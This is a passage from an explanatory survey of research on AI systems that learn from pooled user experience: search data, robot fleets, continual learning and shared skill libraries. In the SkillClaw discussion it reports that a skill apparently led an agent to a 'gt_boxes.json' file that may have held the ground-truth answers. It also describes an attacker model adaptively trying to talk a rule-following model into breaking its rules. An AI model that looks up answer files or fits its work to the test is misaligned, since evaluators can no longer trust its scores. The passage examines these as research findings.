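The useful batch is much smaller for shoppers' records. Brüel Gabrielsson estimated a critical batch of about 200 to 570 sequences of 256 events each, depending on the measure of success. The model needed 7,700 updates to reach the target error with 64 sequences per batch, 1,300 with 1,024, and 1,550 with 2,048. If each sequence came from a different shopper, fewer than 600 people would fill a useful batch. A shop with millions of customers therefore has far more data than one update can use.

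These figures all concern average performance. Even the largest of these batches would seldom include a rare lesson. With 8,192 sessions drawn at random for each update, the refund failure would appear in about one update in 1,200. The developer could do better by choosing which sessions to train on. Li and colleagues did something similar when they favoured problems that the model solved about half the time, because it learns more from a mixture of successes and failures. Past the critical batch size, the main benefit of extra users may be that they give the developer more sessions to choose from.

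### Who benefits from whose data

Economists study the same returns because competitors might be unable to catch a company whose product improves with every customer. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users, which pools different customers' data, from learning within one user, which draws on that customer's repeated use.

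A smart thermostat, an example from Oxera's *Is knowledge power?*, adapts to a household over time, but the next buyer starts from nothing. Google Maps predicts travel times from all its drivers' traffic data, as Canadian Underwriter's *Data collection itself won't turn you into Spotify* (2020) explains, so it works well for someone who installed it this morning. Only learning across users makes a product better for newcomers, but learning within one user gives existing customers a reason to stay, since they would have to teach a rival's product from scratch. An assistant can do both, by passing the postcode fix to everyone and remembering one woman's wish for a quiet room.

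Hagiu and Wright doubt that customer data give a company an unbeatable lead, an idea Hagiu calls "usually wrong" in an article summarized by Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*. A messaging service gains from each new member even when it is already large, because existing members can talk to the newcomer, but additional data often stop adding value much sooner. In speech recognition, according to Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), better AI and public datasets have largely removed the need for a company's own customer data. An assistant's pool could become largely unnecessary in the same way if the next model already includes most of the pool's information.

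Search engines provide the best measurements, because every click gives evidence about which page answers which query. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only how much past user data the algorithm could use. Human assessors then rated the results for 493 queries without knowing which engine or how much data had produced them.

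Cliqz's results for popular queries improved until the search engine had about 20 per cent of its data, then levelled off. Its results for rare queries were worse, but were still improving when it had all of its data. Rare queries made up 74 per cent of traffic, although people typed a typical one only about once a week. Google's results were about as good as Cliqz's on popular queries and clearly better on rare ones. One would expect this if Google's larger pool of data made the difference, but its algorithm and index of web pages also differed from Cliqz's.

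Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because they didn't retrain the algorithm on the reduced data. But the way they simulated less data works in the other direction. They scaled down the number of past clicks on each page and rounded down, so a page with a single click lost it whether they kept 90 per cent of the data or 1 per cent. Removing a random tenth of the clicks would usually have kept that click. The curve for rare queries is therefore probably too steep near the full amount of data.

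Other studies they review support this conclusion. Comparing logs of several hundred billion searches, He and colleagues (2017) found that the share of clicks on the top result rises with the number of past searches, but each additional search adds less. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found that Yahoo's search engine learned faster from additional data when it could follow individual users, so learning from each user's history can speed up learning across users. In an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen (2023), a smaller Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's data, and clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent.

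Cliqz's search engine stored past clicks as counts. For each new query, it looked up the counts for that query and similar ones, much as agents look up notes in a shared text store. One person's click on a rare query could therefore improve the next person's results straight away, whereas learning through weights tends to need many repetitions.

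## Experiments with models and robots that train on one another's experience

Robots need pooled data more than search engines do. A search engine collects clicks with almost no effort, but a robot that packs phones into boxes can learn from only one attempt every two or three minutes, and somebody has to reset the table after each one.

In 2010 James Kuffner, a roboticist then at Google, gave the name cloud robotics to the old idea of linking robots through a shared server. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google tried it with up to 14 robot arms, which made about 800,000 attempts over two months to pick up everyday objects. Using data from all the arms, they trained one network to predict whether a movement would lead to a successful grasp.

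*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) extended data pooling to different kinds of robot by combining 60 datasets from 22 types. It trained a single policy, the network that turns what a robot sees into movements, directly on the mixture. Nothing was added to bridge the differences between the robots, yet data from other robots still improved the result, an effect called positive transfer. The training used existing recordings, whereas more recent experiments let a fleet keep learning while it works.

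### Fleets that practise together

*SOP* (2026) describes a system in which robots practise a task and a person takes over when a robot is about to fail. A central server trains a shared policy on the robots' attempts and the human corrections. The robots usually receive the new weights within seconds or tens of seconds and switch to them between attempts. Ten two-armed robots divided the work of restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes. After three hours, their shared policy succeeded in 94, 96 and 98 per cent of trials on the three tasks.

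Three hours of corrections would probably improve a single robot too, so those figures don't measure the gain from pooling. A second experiment, on shelf restocking only, varied the size of the fleet. The last column below multiplies the minutes by the number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 173.6 |
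| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253.0 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 286.8 |

Pooling experience across four robots cut the time needed to reach 80 per cent by more than half, but used 65 per cent more robot time in total. After 180 robot-minutes of experience, the single robot had passed 80 per cent, while the fleet of four, 45 minutes into its run, had not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fleet, because the server also had only 45 minutes to train instead of 180. It also doesn't show whether a single robot would have reached 92.5 per cent in twelve hours. The researchers suspect that a single robot overfits to the peculiarities of its own workstation, in which case it might never reach that level.

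Practice on the robots was far more useful than extra demonstrations. For a policy with less prior training, 80 more hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent. Practice exposes the mistakes a particular policy makes, which demonstrators can't anticipate.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes up to 96 robots and does without corrections after the initial training. People still reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure, but the robots learn only from their own actions:

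1. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of its recording, ending about a third of a second before the attempt stopped.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for stretches in which the camera images and joint positions were similar, and typically keeps the ten closest.
3. It trains the shared policy more often on what the robots did in those stretches. It never imitates the failed actions.

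A robot that fumbles the charger can thus learn from another robot that was in nearly the same position and got it right.

The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 81.0 to 97.3 per cent. Success at connecting and disconnecting a phone charger rose from 60.0 to 97.5 per cent, while flower arranging had little room to improve, with failures falling from two in 120 trials to one. On all five tasks, the policies also did better than six people who steered the robots by remote control, by 16.7 percentage points on average. The comparison covered only tasks that the researchers had chosen and trained the robots to do.

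For phone packaging, the policy's success rate started at 79.2 per cent and reached 86.7 per cent with 16 robots and 98.3 per cent with 96 robots. With 120 trials each, the first improvement could be chance, but the second is too large for that to be likely. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleet also had six times as much data. Nobody ran 16 robots for six times as long, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more machines from that of more practice. A method that learned on a single robot scored 12.3 points lower on average over the five tasks, but it also used a different algorithm and human corrections.

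Keeping so many robots running was manageable. During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average across the fleet, but the system restarted only the affected robot, and faults took up 1.3 per cent of total robot time. Both fleet studies used robots made by AgiBot, which presents *SOP* on its own research site and has a commercial interest in promoting large fleets.

### When another machine's data help

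Even robots of the same model differ in their hardware and calibration. Before the 96-robot experiment, the researchers gave the policies a round of training with human corrections. On the three harder tasks, training on only one robot could make a policy worse. They think the policy may have overfitted to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Data from other robots help the policy learn what is common to all the machines rather than the peculiarities of one.

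A small pool can also do harm. When eight robots practised without corrections, success at stool assembly and phone packaging fell below the starting level. According to the researchers, eight robots don't succeed in enough different situations, so the search for a similar success often finds a poor match. But in the round with human corrections, stool assembly got worse again as the fleet grew, perhaps because the supervisors couldn't keep up.

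The benefit of shared experience also depends on how much data a machine already has of its own. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that tests of language models routinely show earlier tasks giving no help with later ones, or making them harder. It notes that past experience adds nothing when a model has plenty of data for the task at hand. Hu and colleagues' web agents fit this pattern, since shared experience mainly helped users whose own history didn't cover a site.

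### Agents that choose whose skills to reuse

A fleet with one shared policy cannot reject unhelpful data. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative called shared experience lifelong learning. Each agent has its own model and learns tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones. Agents exchange knowledge over a network, and no central authority decides what each one learns.

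Agents could share what they learn in several forms. Almost any model can use raw data, but sending data takes up bandwidth and exposes private information. Weights are more compact, but generally only a model of the same design can use them. Agents could also exchange small parts of a model, or symbols in a common language. If agents broadcast whatever they learn, all of them get it at once, but repeated messages fill up a large network. If they ask only when they need something, they save bandwidth but may miss knowledge they didn't know to ask for.

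Soltoggio and colleagues suggest measuring success by how much better *n* agents perform than one agent in the same time, and by how much sooner they reach a given level. They expect the first advantage to shrink if the tasks stay the same, as with the twelve quirks of the booking site. Their article proposes a research programme but reports no experiment, and its performance curves describe fictional agents.

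Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, built a system of this kind called MOSAIC. Soltoggio is one of the researchers. All agents start from the same frozen network, and an agent learns a task by learning a mask, which specifies the connections to keep and those to switch off. The agents share masks as follows:

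1. An agent summarizes its task as a list of numbers, computed from 128 samples of what it saw, what it did and what reward it received. It sends this summary and its current score to the other agents.
2. The others reply with their own summaries and scores.
3. The agent requests masks only from agents that score higher than it does and whose tasks are similar enough (a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means that the summaries point in the same direction).
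4. It combines these masks with its own and continues training, including on how much weight each mask should get.

At the start, an agent with a score of *r*, between 0 and 1, gives its own mask a weight of 0.5 + 0.5*r*. The borrowed masks share the rest equally, so their combined weight falls from 0.5 for an agent with a score of 0 to zero for an agent with a perfect score.

In the first test, 28 agents each learned to find a reward in a branching maze of images. The mazes came in four unrelated sets, each with seven depths. When the agents shared what they learned, they reached a combined score of 26.0 out of 28, compared with 9.6 when they worked alone. On average, they failed two tasks when sharing and 18 when working alone.

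The difference came from the deep mazes. In the deepest, random choices lead to the reward about once in 130 million attempts, so an isolated agent almost never receives a reward to learn from. When agents shared, those in shallow mazes succeeded first, and agents in deeper ones built on their masks. This gain came from the variety of the tasks. Extra data may explain the robots' gain, but here both groups had the same total amount of practice. A single agent that worked through the depths in order might have made the same progress, but each isolated agent saw only one depth.

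Sharing also helped in 14 tasks that involved crossing connected rooms, raising the combined score from 3.96 to 9.04. In a third set, of 14 grid mazes, the isolated agents did well, and sharing raised the score only from 10.78 to 11.67. But the sharing agents reached three quarters of the maximum score after 119 rounds of training, compared with 291 for the isolated agents.

Nath and colleagues also used the grid mazes to train four models that pooled everything, each learning all 14 tasks with shared weights. The best scored 8.83 and the worst 0.31, and all four did worse than agents that shared nothing. Two of them learned faster than MOSAIC at first, reaching half the maximum in 24 and 54 rounds rather than 90, but then levelled off. The likely reason is interference, in which learning one task disturbs the weights that another depends on. The four models also differed from MOSAIC in design,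 so pooling may not explain the whole difference in results.

A cleaner test removed one rule at a time from MOSAIC in the image mazes. Without the similarity rule, agents also borrowed from unrelated tasks, and the score fell from 26.0 to 20.1, which was still twice what isolated agents achieved. Without the rule about higher scores, the agents still reached 25.6 but took about twice as long to get to half the maximum. These were small networks in simple simulated worlds, with tasks that fell into neater groups than people's requests to an assistant do.

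### Language models that learn while people use them

The reactions an assistant gets in use can show how well it did, even though no one scores each task. A user who asks the same question again is probably dissatisfied, and an error message from a tool shows that a command failed. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use these reactions to train the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on people's own computers.

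The users' assistants all query one model on a server. When the next message or tool result arrives, a second model scores the previous answer as good, bad or neutral. It also checks whether the message or result contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". If so, it condenses the correction into a hint, and the original model reads the conversation again with the hint added. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to each word of its old answer, and training moves the model towards those new probabilities even when the hint is absent. This is self-distillation, in which a model with extra information acts as the teacher for the same model without it. In the experiment with users, the system updated the weights after every 16 samples while continuing to answer requests.

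Wang and colleagues used a larger language model to simulate three users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these wishes in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions each user needed before the model's first answer was satisfactory three times in a row. They compared training on both scores and hints with training on only one of the two, and with two products that store notes without changing the model's weights.

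| Method | One system shared by three users | A separate system for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, from scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Weights, from scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Weights, from hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Stored notes (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, the best method of updating weights was no faster than stored notes. It was faster only when the three users shared a model, which is the most direct evidence here of a gain from pooling in a language model's weights. Pooling saved each user about five sessions. By the time a user was satisfied, the other two had contributed about 21 sessions in total, so each of their sessions replaced roughly a quarter of one of the user's own.

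The benefit from sharing is surprising because these were personal preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three goals are linked inside the model. Perhaps all three users were teaching it to depart from its usual style. The users also asked for different kinds of work, so the model could use the request to choose a style. If two students had opposite tastes, training on both would push the same weights in opposite directions. The experiment had only three simulated users, each with one simple preference, so it can't show how often that would happen among real people.

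*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, which shows how much a model can learn from a single stream of experience. The name stands for continual learning as a service, and any agent can use the system through an ordinary chat interface. The researchers gave a model with 8 billion weights a set of complicated rules to follow while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, adapting its attacks as the defender improved. The defender went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and after each group, the researchers tested it on all five.

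The untrained model followed the rules in 27.2 per cent of cases. Putting examples from earlier scenarios in its context lowered that rate slightly, to 24.1 per cent, while weight updates with self-distillation raised it to 75.2 per cent. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the reverse. The changing attacker may be part of the reason, because examples of old attacks are of little help against new ones.

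The experiment had no second user, so it doesn't measure the gain from pooling. The 75.2 per cent figure also includes scenarios the model had trained on. Its success rate on scenarios it hadn't yet reached better indicates what other users might gain, and this averaged 61.2 per cent with self-distillation and 28.3 per cent with examples in context. These scenarios still came from the same set of tasks, and other users might bring quite different tasks.

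### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

A shared model that learns from one user may lose a skill that another user relies on. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights serve many skills. If this week's sessions are all about refunds, each update moves the weights towards handling refunds, and the new data includes no hotel bookings to show that the model is getting worse at them. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1980s, and Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that larger language models forget more when developers train them on one task after another.

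Forgetting is the model's best success rate on each group of scenarios minus its success rate at the end. If a model once handled 70 per cent of a group and finally handles 62, it has forgotten eight points. The model with self-distillation forgot 4.2 points on average. The version with examples in its context forgot 8.9, so leaving the weights unchanged doesn't prevent forgetting when new examples displace or confuse old ones.

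The most common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tested it on models that learned a series of languages, with 100 billion tokens for each language. Replay made learning more stable and prevented forgetting. Gradient alignment, which favours changes to the weights that suit both the old and new material, did the same.

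Replaying old data requires storage and extra training time. In *SOP*, old demonstrations make up between 20 and 80 per cent of the training data for each task, depending on whether the policy's recent errors are larger on old or new data. To cover the same amount of new experience, the server has to process 1.25 times as much data at 20 per cent as it would without replay, and five times as much at 80 per cent. An assistant that used replay would also have to keep users' sessions, which some users may want deleted.

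Too much replay can also hold back new learning. *Beyond Retention* (2026) calls replay the most effective general remedy. It found, however, that heavy replay improved performance on older language tasks but severely harmed code generation. The paper suggests that code depends on more fragile structures in the model. A shared assistant does both kinds of work, so one replay setting for all its users could protect some skills while harming others.

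Fallah and colleagues instead use replay to learn more from each recent session. With one of their training methods, performance improved as they raised the number of updates per session to 25, but training became unstable at 50. After that many updates, the model had changed so much that its old answers were a poor basis for correcting it.

A second remedy freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose one layer of a model holds a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, *W*. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. Training then adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1 per cent as many. The developer can remove the add-on to restore the original model, and can send the add-on to other copies while transferring little data.

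However, a small add-on can also learn less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper that Fallah and colleagues cite, describes this tradeoff. Fallah and colleagues use LoRA throughout, and some of their models still forgot a good deal, because new training can overwrite what the add-on learned earlier.

Self-distillation also reduced forgetting. With LoRA and replay also in place, it lost 4.2 points to forgetting, compared with 5.4 and 8.3 for two methods that learned from scores alone. Those two methods reached only 49.0 and 43.9 per cent success at the end. The model's own revised answers stay fairly close to what it would have produced anyway, so learning from them may disturb its other skills less. But self-distillation needs feedback in words, which users often don't give. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the system learned most slowly from hints alone and worked well only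 when it could also use the scores. It needed eight graphics processors to serve and train a model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

These experiments were also short. The CLaaS model went through 100 scenarios, and *SOP*'s robots trained for three hours on three kinds of task. *SOP* leaves open how a fleet could keep acquiring new skills without catastrophic forgetting, which a shared assistant would have to do for years.

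## Experiments with shared written skills and memories

A model with fixed weights can still improve if the software around it changes what the model reads before it starts work. The usual process has five steps:

1. The software records a session, including the request, each tool call and its result, and how the task ended.
2. A language model reads the record and extracts a procedure.
3. The system tests the procedure by running tasks with and without it.
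4. If the procedure helps, the system stores it in a skill library.
5. When another user brings a similar task, the agent loads the procedure into its context and follows it.

An illustrative skill for an agent that keeps trying to open missing files could look like this:

```
name: validate-file-existence
description: Check that input files exist before opening them.
  Use when a task names a document, image or video.
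  NOT for tasks that only create new files.
```

1. List the contents of the folder named in the task.
2. Confirm that every input file is there.
3. Only then read, convert or analyse the files.
```

In many systems the agent first sees only a skill's name and description, and loads the instructions if the description fits the task. The description therefore has to make clear when the skill doesn't apply.

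### How SkillClaw updates its library

SkillClaw, which Ma and colleagues published in April 2026, runs these steps once a day. It condenses each uploaded session into a list of actions and outcomes with a summary of 8 to 15 sentences, and groups the sessions by skill. Sessions without a skill form their own group, which may provide material for new skills.

A separate agent, the evolver, then reads each group. It can refine the skill, create a new one for a pattern that no existing skill covers, or skip the group. If agents have been loading a sound skill for the wrong tasks, the evolver sometimes rewrites only the description. A new or refined skill reaches users the next day only if it beats the current library in an overnight test.

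The evolver's instructions are to make no change when in doubt and to work out what caused each failure. If a skill gives the correct network port but an agent guesses a different one, the agent caused the failure, and the evolver should leave the skill alone. It should also leave out general advice, such as how to retry after an error, because the agent should be able to handle that itself. A skill should contain facts about the environment that an agent would otherwise have to discover, like the postcode fix.

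### Six days with eight users

Ma and colleagues tested SkillClaw with eight simulated users over six days. The agents used Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model and worked on tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark for agents.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 6 | New instructions that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 60.34% | Summarize workplace messages in a strict order of steps |
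| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 30.00% | 34.55% | Check that a file exists before opening it |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 21.80% | Check the working folder and input files first |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 24.00% | 32.00% | Save changes another way when an upload to a code repository fails; copy a repository into the right folder |

Scores rose in all four categories, and the creative score nearly doubled, although from a very low base. Most of the accepted changes were plain procedures. Even in the safety category, they dealt with failed logins and misplaced folders in the version-control tool Git. The agents often seem to have failed because they didn't know their environment, a problem that a short note can fix.

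The gains soon levelled off. Counting each category separately, the evolver proposed new or revised skills 19 times, and six of these proposals passed the overnight test. Outside the safety category, none passed after the first night. The evolver kept proposing more ambitious procedures, such as one for turning documents and videos into posters and web pages, but none did better than the simple check of the working folder.

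The later rises in the table probably did not come from new skills. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement in search to a series of updates, but their own log shows that the rise from 30.00 to 34.55 per cent on day 4 followed a retest of an unchanged library, as did the entire eight-point rise in safety on day 5. The daily scores never fall and often repeat to the second decimal, so each appears to be the best result so far rather than a new measurement. If so, repeated testing could raise the scores without any improvement in the skills.

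Chance could also produce a similar number of acceptances. Suppose that no change made any difference, and that each night's score was a random draw that the system accepted if it was the best so far. The first night's score would beat the starting score half the time, the second night's would be the best of three a third of the time, and so on:

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 1.59 acceptances per category

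Over four categories, chance alone would produce about 6.4 acceptances. The log has eight, counting the two retests. However, all four categories had an acceptance on the first night, which would happen by chance only one time in 16. The first changes also fixed obvious faults, so they probably did help.

A separate test with three custom requests shows more clearly what a skill can fix. After one round of changes, success at saving a report rose from 28.3 to 100 per cent, because the agent had lacked only details such as where to save the file and in what format. Success at basic information extraction rose from 21.7 to 69.6 per cent, but success at working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1 to 48.0 per cent. Ma and colleagues designed these requests to isolate faults they had already seen, so the average gain of 42.1 points is weak evidence about gains in ordinary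 work.

None of these figures measures the gain from pooling, because Ma and colleagues didn't run SkillClaw with a single user for comparison. One user who ran into a missing file could have produced the same file check. With eight users, somebody would probably run into one sooner, but the experiment can't show how much sooner.

The overnight test also reused the day's own benchmark tasks, so a skill could pass by fitting those tasks closely. The accepted social skill is even named "03_task6", which is a task identifier. In another task, which required detecting objects in images, the agent followed a skill's instruction to look through nearby files and found one called "gt_boxes.json". In image recognition, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", the correct answers. The file may have been a legitimate input, but if it contained the answers, the skill had helped the agent find them.

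Ma and colleagues report on four of WildClawBench's six categories and leave the other two to a future version of their paper, so it is unclear whether shared skills would help or hurt in those two.

### Merging skills without sharing sessions

*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) includes the comparison with single users that SkillClaw lacks. The system is meant for organizations that can't share their sessions with each other. It adapts federated learning to text. Each organization keeps its own records and sends only proposed changes to a shared skill document.

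In each round, three of ten clients run their own tasks with the current document. A language model at each client then proposes a limited number of edits, which can add or replace a rule, and summarizes the failures that prompted them. A second model replaces names and other private details with placeholders. An audit compares the text with a list of private values from the client's data and sends it back if any still appear.

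The server removes duplicate edits and merges the rest into a candidate document. All ten clients test the candidate on their own validation tasks and report only their success rates. The server publishes the candidate if the combined score is at least as good as before, and the process stops after two rejections in a row.

Lan and colleagues tested the results on separate tasks. In the table, "alone" is the average for clients that each developed their own document without exchanging anything, and "all data together" means one process could read everybody's sessions.

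| Task | Model | No skill | Alone | FedSkillGit | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| | Qwen3.5-flash | 77.7% | 80.1% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| | Gemini3-flash | 79.2% | 77.2% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7% | 27.2% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| | Qwen3.5-flash | 23.2% | 25.6% | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| | Gemini3-flash | 31.2% | 31.2% | 40.0% | 41.6% |
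| Questions about documents | GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 82.8% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| | Qwen3.5-flash | 77.6% | 83.7% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| | Gemini3-flash | 86.6% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 91.4% |

Pooling beat working alone in all nine cases, by 1.6 to 10.1 points. On average, a client's own experience raised the score by 3.9 points over using no skill, and pooling added another 4.3. Two large gains with Gemini raised the average for pooling, and the median was 2.5 points. The smallest gains may be noise. Nearly all the mathematics scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests the test had 125 questions, and a gain of 1.6 points would then be two more correct answers.

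The largest gain came with Gemini on general questions, where the documents that clients wrote alone lowered the average score by two points, while the shared document raised it by 8.1. Perhaps each client had drawn rules from coincidences in its own small set of tasks, much as a robot can overfit to its own workstation. A rule that has to work for ten clients is less likely to be based on a coincidence.

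With the sessions kept private, the median score was only 0.8 points below the result with all data pooled, and in two cases the score was higher. With the model that removes private details, 81 per cent of submissions passed the audit at the first attempt, compared with 33 per cent without it. But the audit checks for listed values, such as names and numbers, so a rule could pass and still reveal how a company handles refunds.

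Lan and colleagues also varied how many of the ten clients took part in each round. The document stopped improving after 13 rounds with one client per round, and after three rounds with five. That is a total of 13 client contributions in the first case and 15 in the second, and the settings in between needed 14 to 16. Pooling therefore sped up learning without reducing the total experience needed, as it did for the ten agents that shared records.

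With 30 per cent of clients taking part in each round, a group of 100 needed nine rounds (270 contributions) and a group of ten needed five (15 contributions). Lan and colleagues explain that early edits fix faults everyone agrees on, while later ones deal with failures that clients disagree about. The researchers measured only the number of rounds here, so it is unclear whether the larger group ended up with a better document.

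### Keeping a record of what failed

A skill library normally keeps only the procedures that worked, so the system may propose the same bad fix when a similar problem comes up again. FedSkillGit avoids some of these repeats by keeping a shared record of failures and rejected edits. When Lan and colleagues withheld the record from the model that proposes edits, GPT-5.4-mini's score on general questions fell from 78.6 to 76.9 per cent.

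*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and Virginia Tech, centres on such a record. The system separately stores the raw sessions, a wiki of lessons from them, and the skills. The wiki has pages on recurring errors and successful strategies, and it lists every proposed change with its test result. When a new skill fails its test, the system restores the old one but removes nothing from the wiki.

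In one example, an agent in a simulated household moved objects back and forth without finishing its chores. The system first proposed a skill instructing the agent to pursue its goal more directly, but this failed the test. With that failure on record, the system next proposed a concrete rule never to return an item to where it came from, which passed. The system later added a rule to perform each type of operation only once per item.

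Tang and colleagues measured the wiki's contribution using the model Gemini-3.5-Flash on four sets of tasks. The average score was 40.4 per cent without skills, 48.7 per cent with skills developed without a wiki, and 63.7 per cent with the full system. The score fell to 60.9 per cent when the agent that did the practice tasks could also read the wiki. Tang and colleagues suspect that this agent used the wiki to solve problems, so its sessions revealed less about what the skills still lacked.

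WikiSkill's wiki may also delay the levelling-off that occurred in SkillClaw. Depending on the type of task, 42 to 61 per cent of WikiSkill's accepted changes came after the first two of its eight rounds. But its tasks were different from SkillClaw's, so the wiki may not be the reason.

WikiSkill learned from practice tasks, without separate users, so its results don't measure pooling either. The model that proposed changes could also see the correct answers to those tasks, which a deployed assistant rarely could. But the comparison suggests that a shared library loses useful information if it keeps only the changes that worked. If one user's agent has already tried entering the dates first on the booking site and failed, a note about it could save other users' agents from trying the same thing.

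### New tasks and other models

Skills carry over to new tasks of the same kind. WikiSkill developed its spreadsheet skills on 80 tasks, used 40 more to accept or reject changes, and was then tested on 280 new ones. Across five types of task, average scores rose by 12.3 to 23.9 points, depending on the model. Each figure is an average of three complete runs, which makes it more reliable than SkillClaw's results. None of these studies tested whether a spreadsheet skill helps with a different kind of task, such as a refund dispute.

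Transfer between models is less predictable. Tang and colleagues gave five models one another's skills, with these results on the spreadsheet tasks:

| Model doing the work | No skill | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% |
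| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

Skills from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model helped every other model, and three of them did better with its skills than with their own. With their own skills, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 33.6 per cent and Gemma scored 68.0 per cent. Skills from the smallest model helped that model but cut Gemini's score by almost two thirds. They contained workarounds for the smallest model's weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skills also added so many checks that Gemini sometimes ran out of steps before finishing.

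In mathematics, the same small model's skills raised Gemini's score from 33.0 to 67.5 per cent and Gemma's from 33.9 to 73.1. Gemma's own skills raised its score only to 56.7. A weak model can therefore write down a good method that a stronger model carries out better. Sometimes the weak model can't use the method itself. On long documents, the small model's skills lowered its own score from 30.2 to 28.5 per cent but raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 42.1 to 52.9.

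When all copies run the same model, this problem arises only when the developer replaces that model. The new model would start with a library of skills written for the old one, and some of them might make it perform worse. The developer would have to retest at least the skills that describe a way of working. A fact such as the postcode fix should still apply.

The software around a model can affect whether skills help. *EvoClawBench* (2026) tested skills that agents wrote after their own runs in two agent programs, OpenClaw and nanobot. With these skills, GPT-5.4 fell from 18.63 to 1.14 points in OpenClaw but stayed above 96 in nanobot. Some other combinations of model and program improved. An organization that shares skills between agent programs can't assume that a skill tested in one will be harmless in another.

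A skill might transfer better if it came from several models. In *MultiEvoSkill*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models from different companies propose and debate changes to one skill, which is a diagram of steps and branches instead of prose. They then tested the effect of leaving out each model on three sets of planning tasks. Leaving out any one model lowered the score on every set, by 0.94 to 26.17 points. The largest loss came from removing GPT-5.6-Luna.

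In the main comparison, a method called SkillOpt did almost as well with GPT-5.6-Luna as its only author, which weakens the case for diversity. It scored 53.54 per cent on the planning test with the 26-point loss, compared with 53.88 for the four models together, and the difference was even smaller on two of the other four tests. The large loss may reflect how much Du and colleagues' own procedure depends on its best model more than what the other three contribute. Du and colleagues also warn that a skill can overfit to a set of selection tasks if the system repeatedly reuses the set, which may apply to SkillClaw's overnight tests as well.

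### As the library grows

The libraries in these experiments were tiny. WikiSkill's runs ended with an average of between one and two skills, and FedSkillGit maintained a single document. Both systems put the full text into the model's context, so the agent never had to find the right skill. Tang and colleagues did this to measure the quality of the skills without search errors affecting the results.

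A library for millions of users couldn't work this way. With 10,000 skills and a 50-word description of each, an agent would have to read half a million words before starting a task, so the system has to search for skills that might help first. Suppose the right skill raises the success rate from 50 to 90 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to 40. If the search finds the right skill nine times out of ten, the agent succeeds in 85 per cent of tasks (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40). If it finds the right skill half the time, the rate is 65 per cent. If it finds the right skill less than one time in five, the agent would succeed more often without the library.

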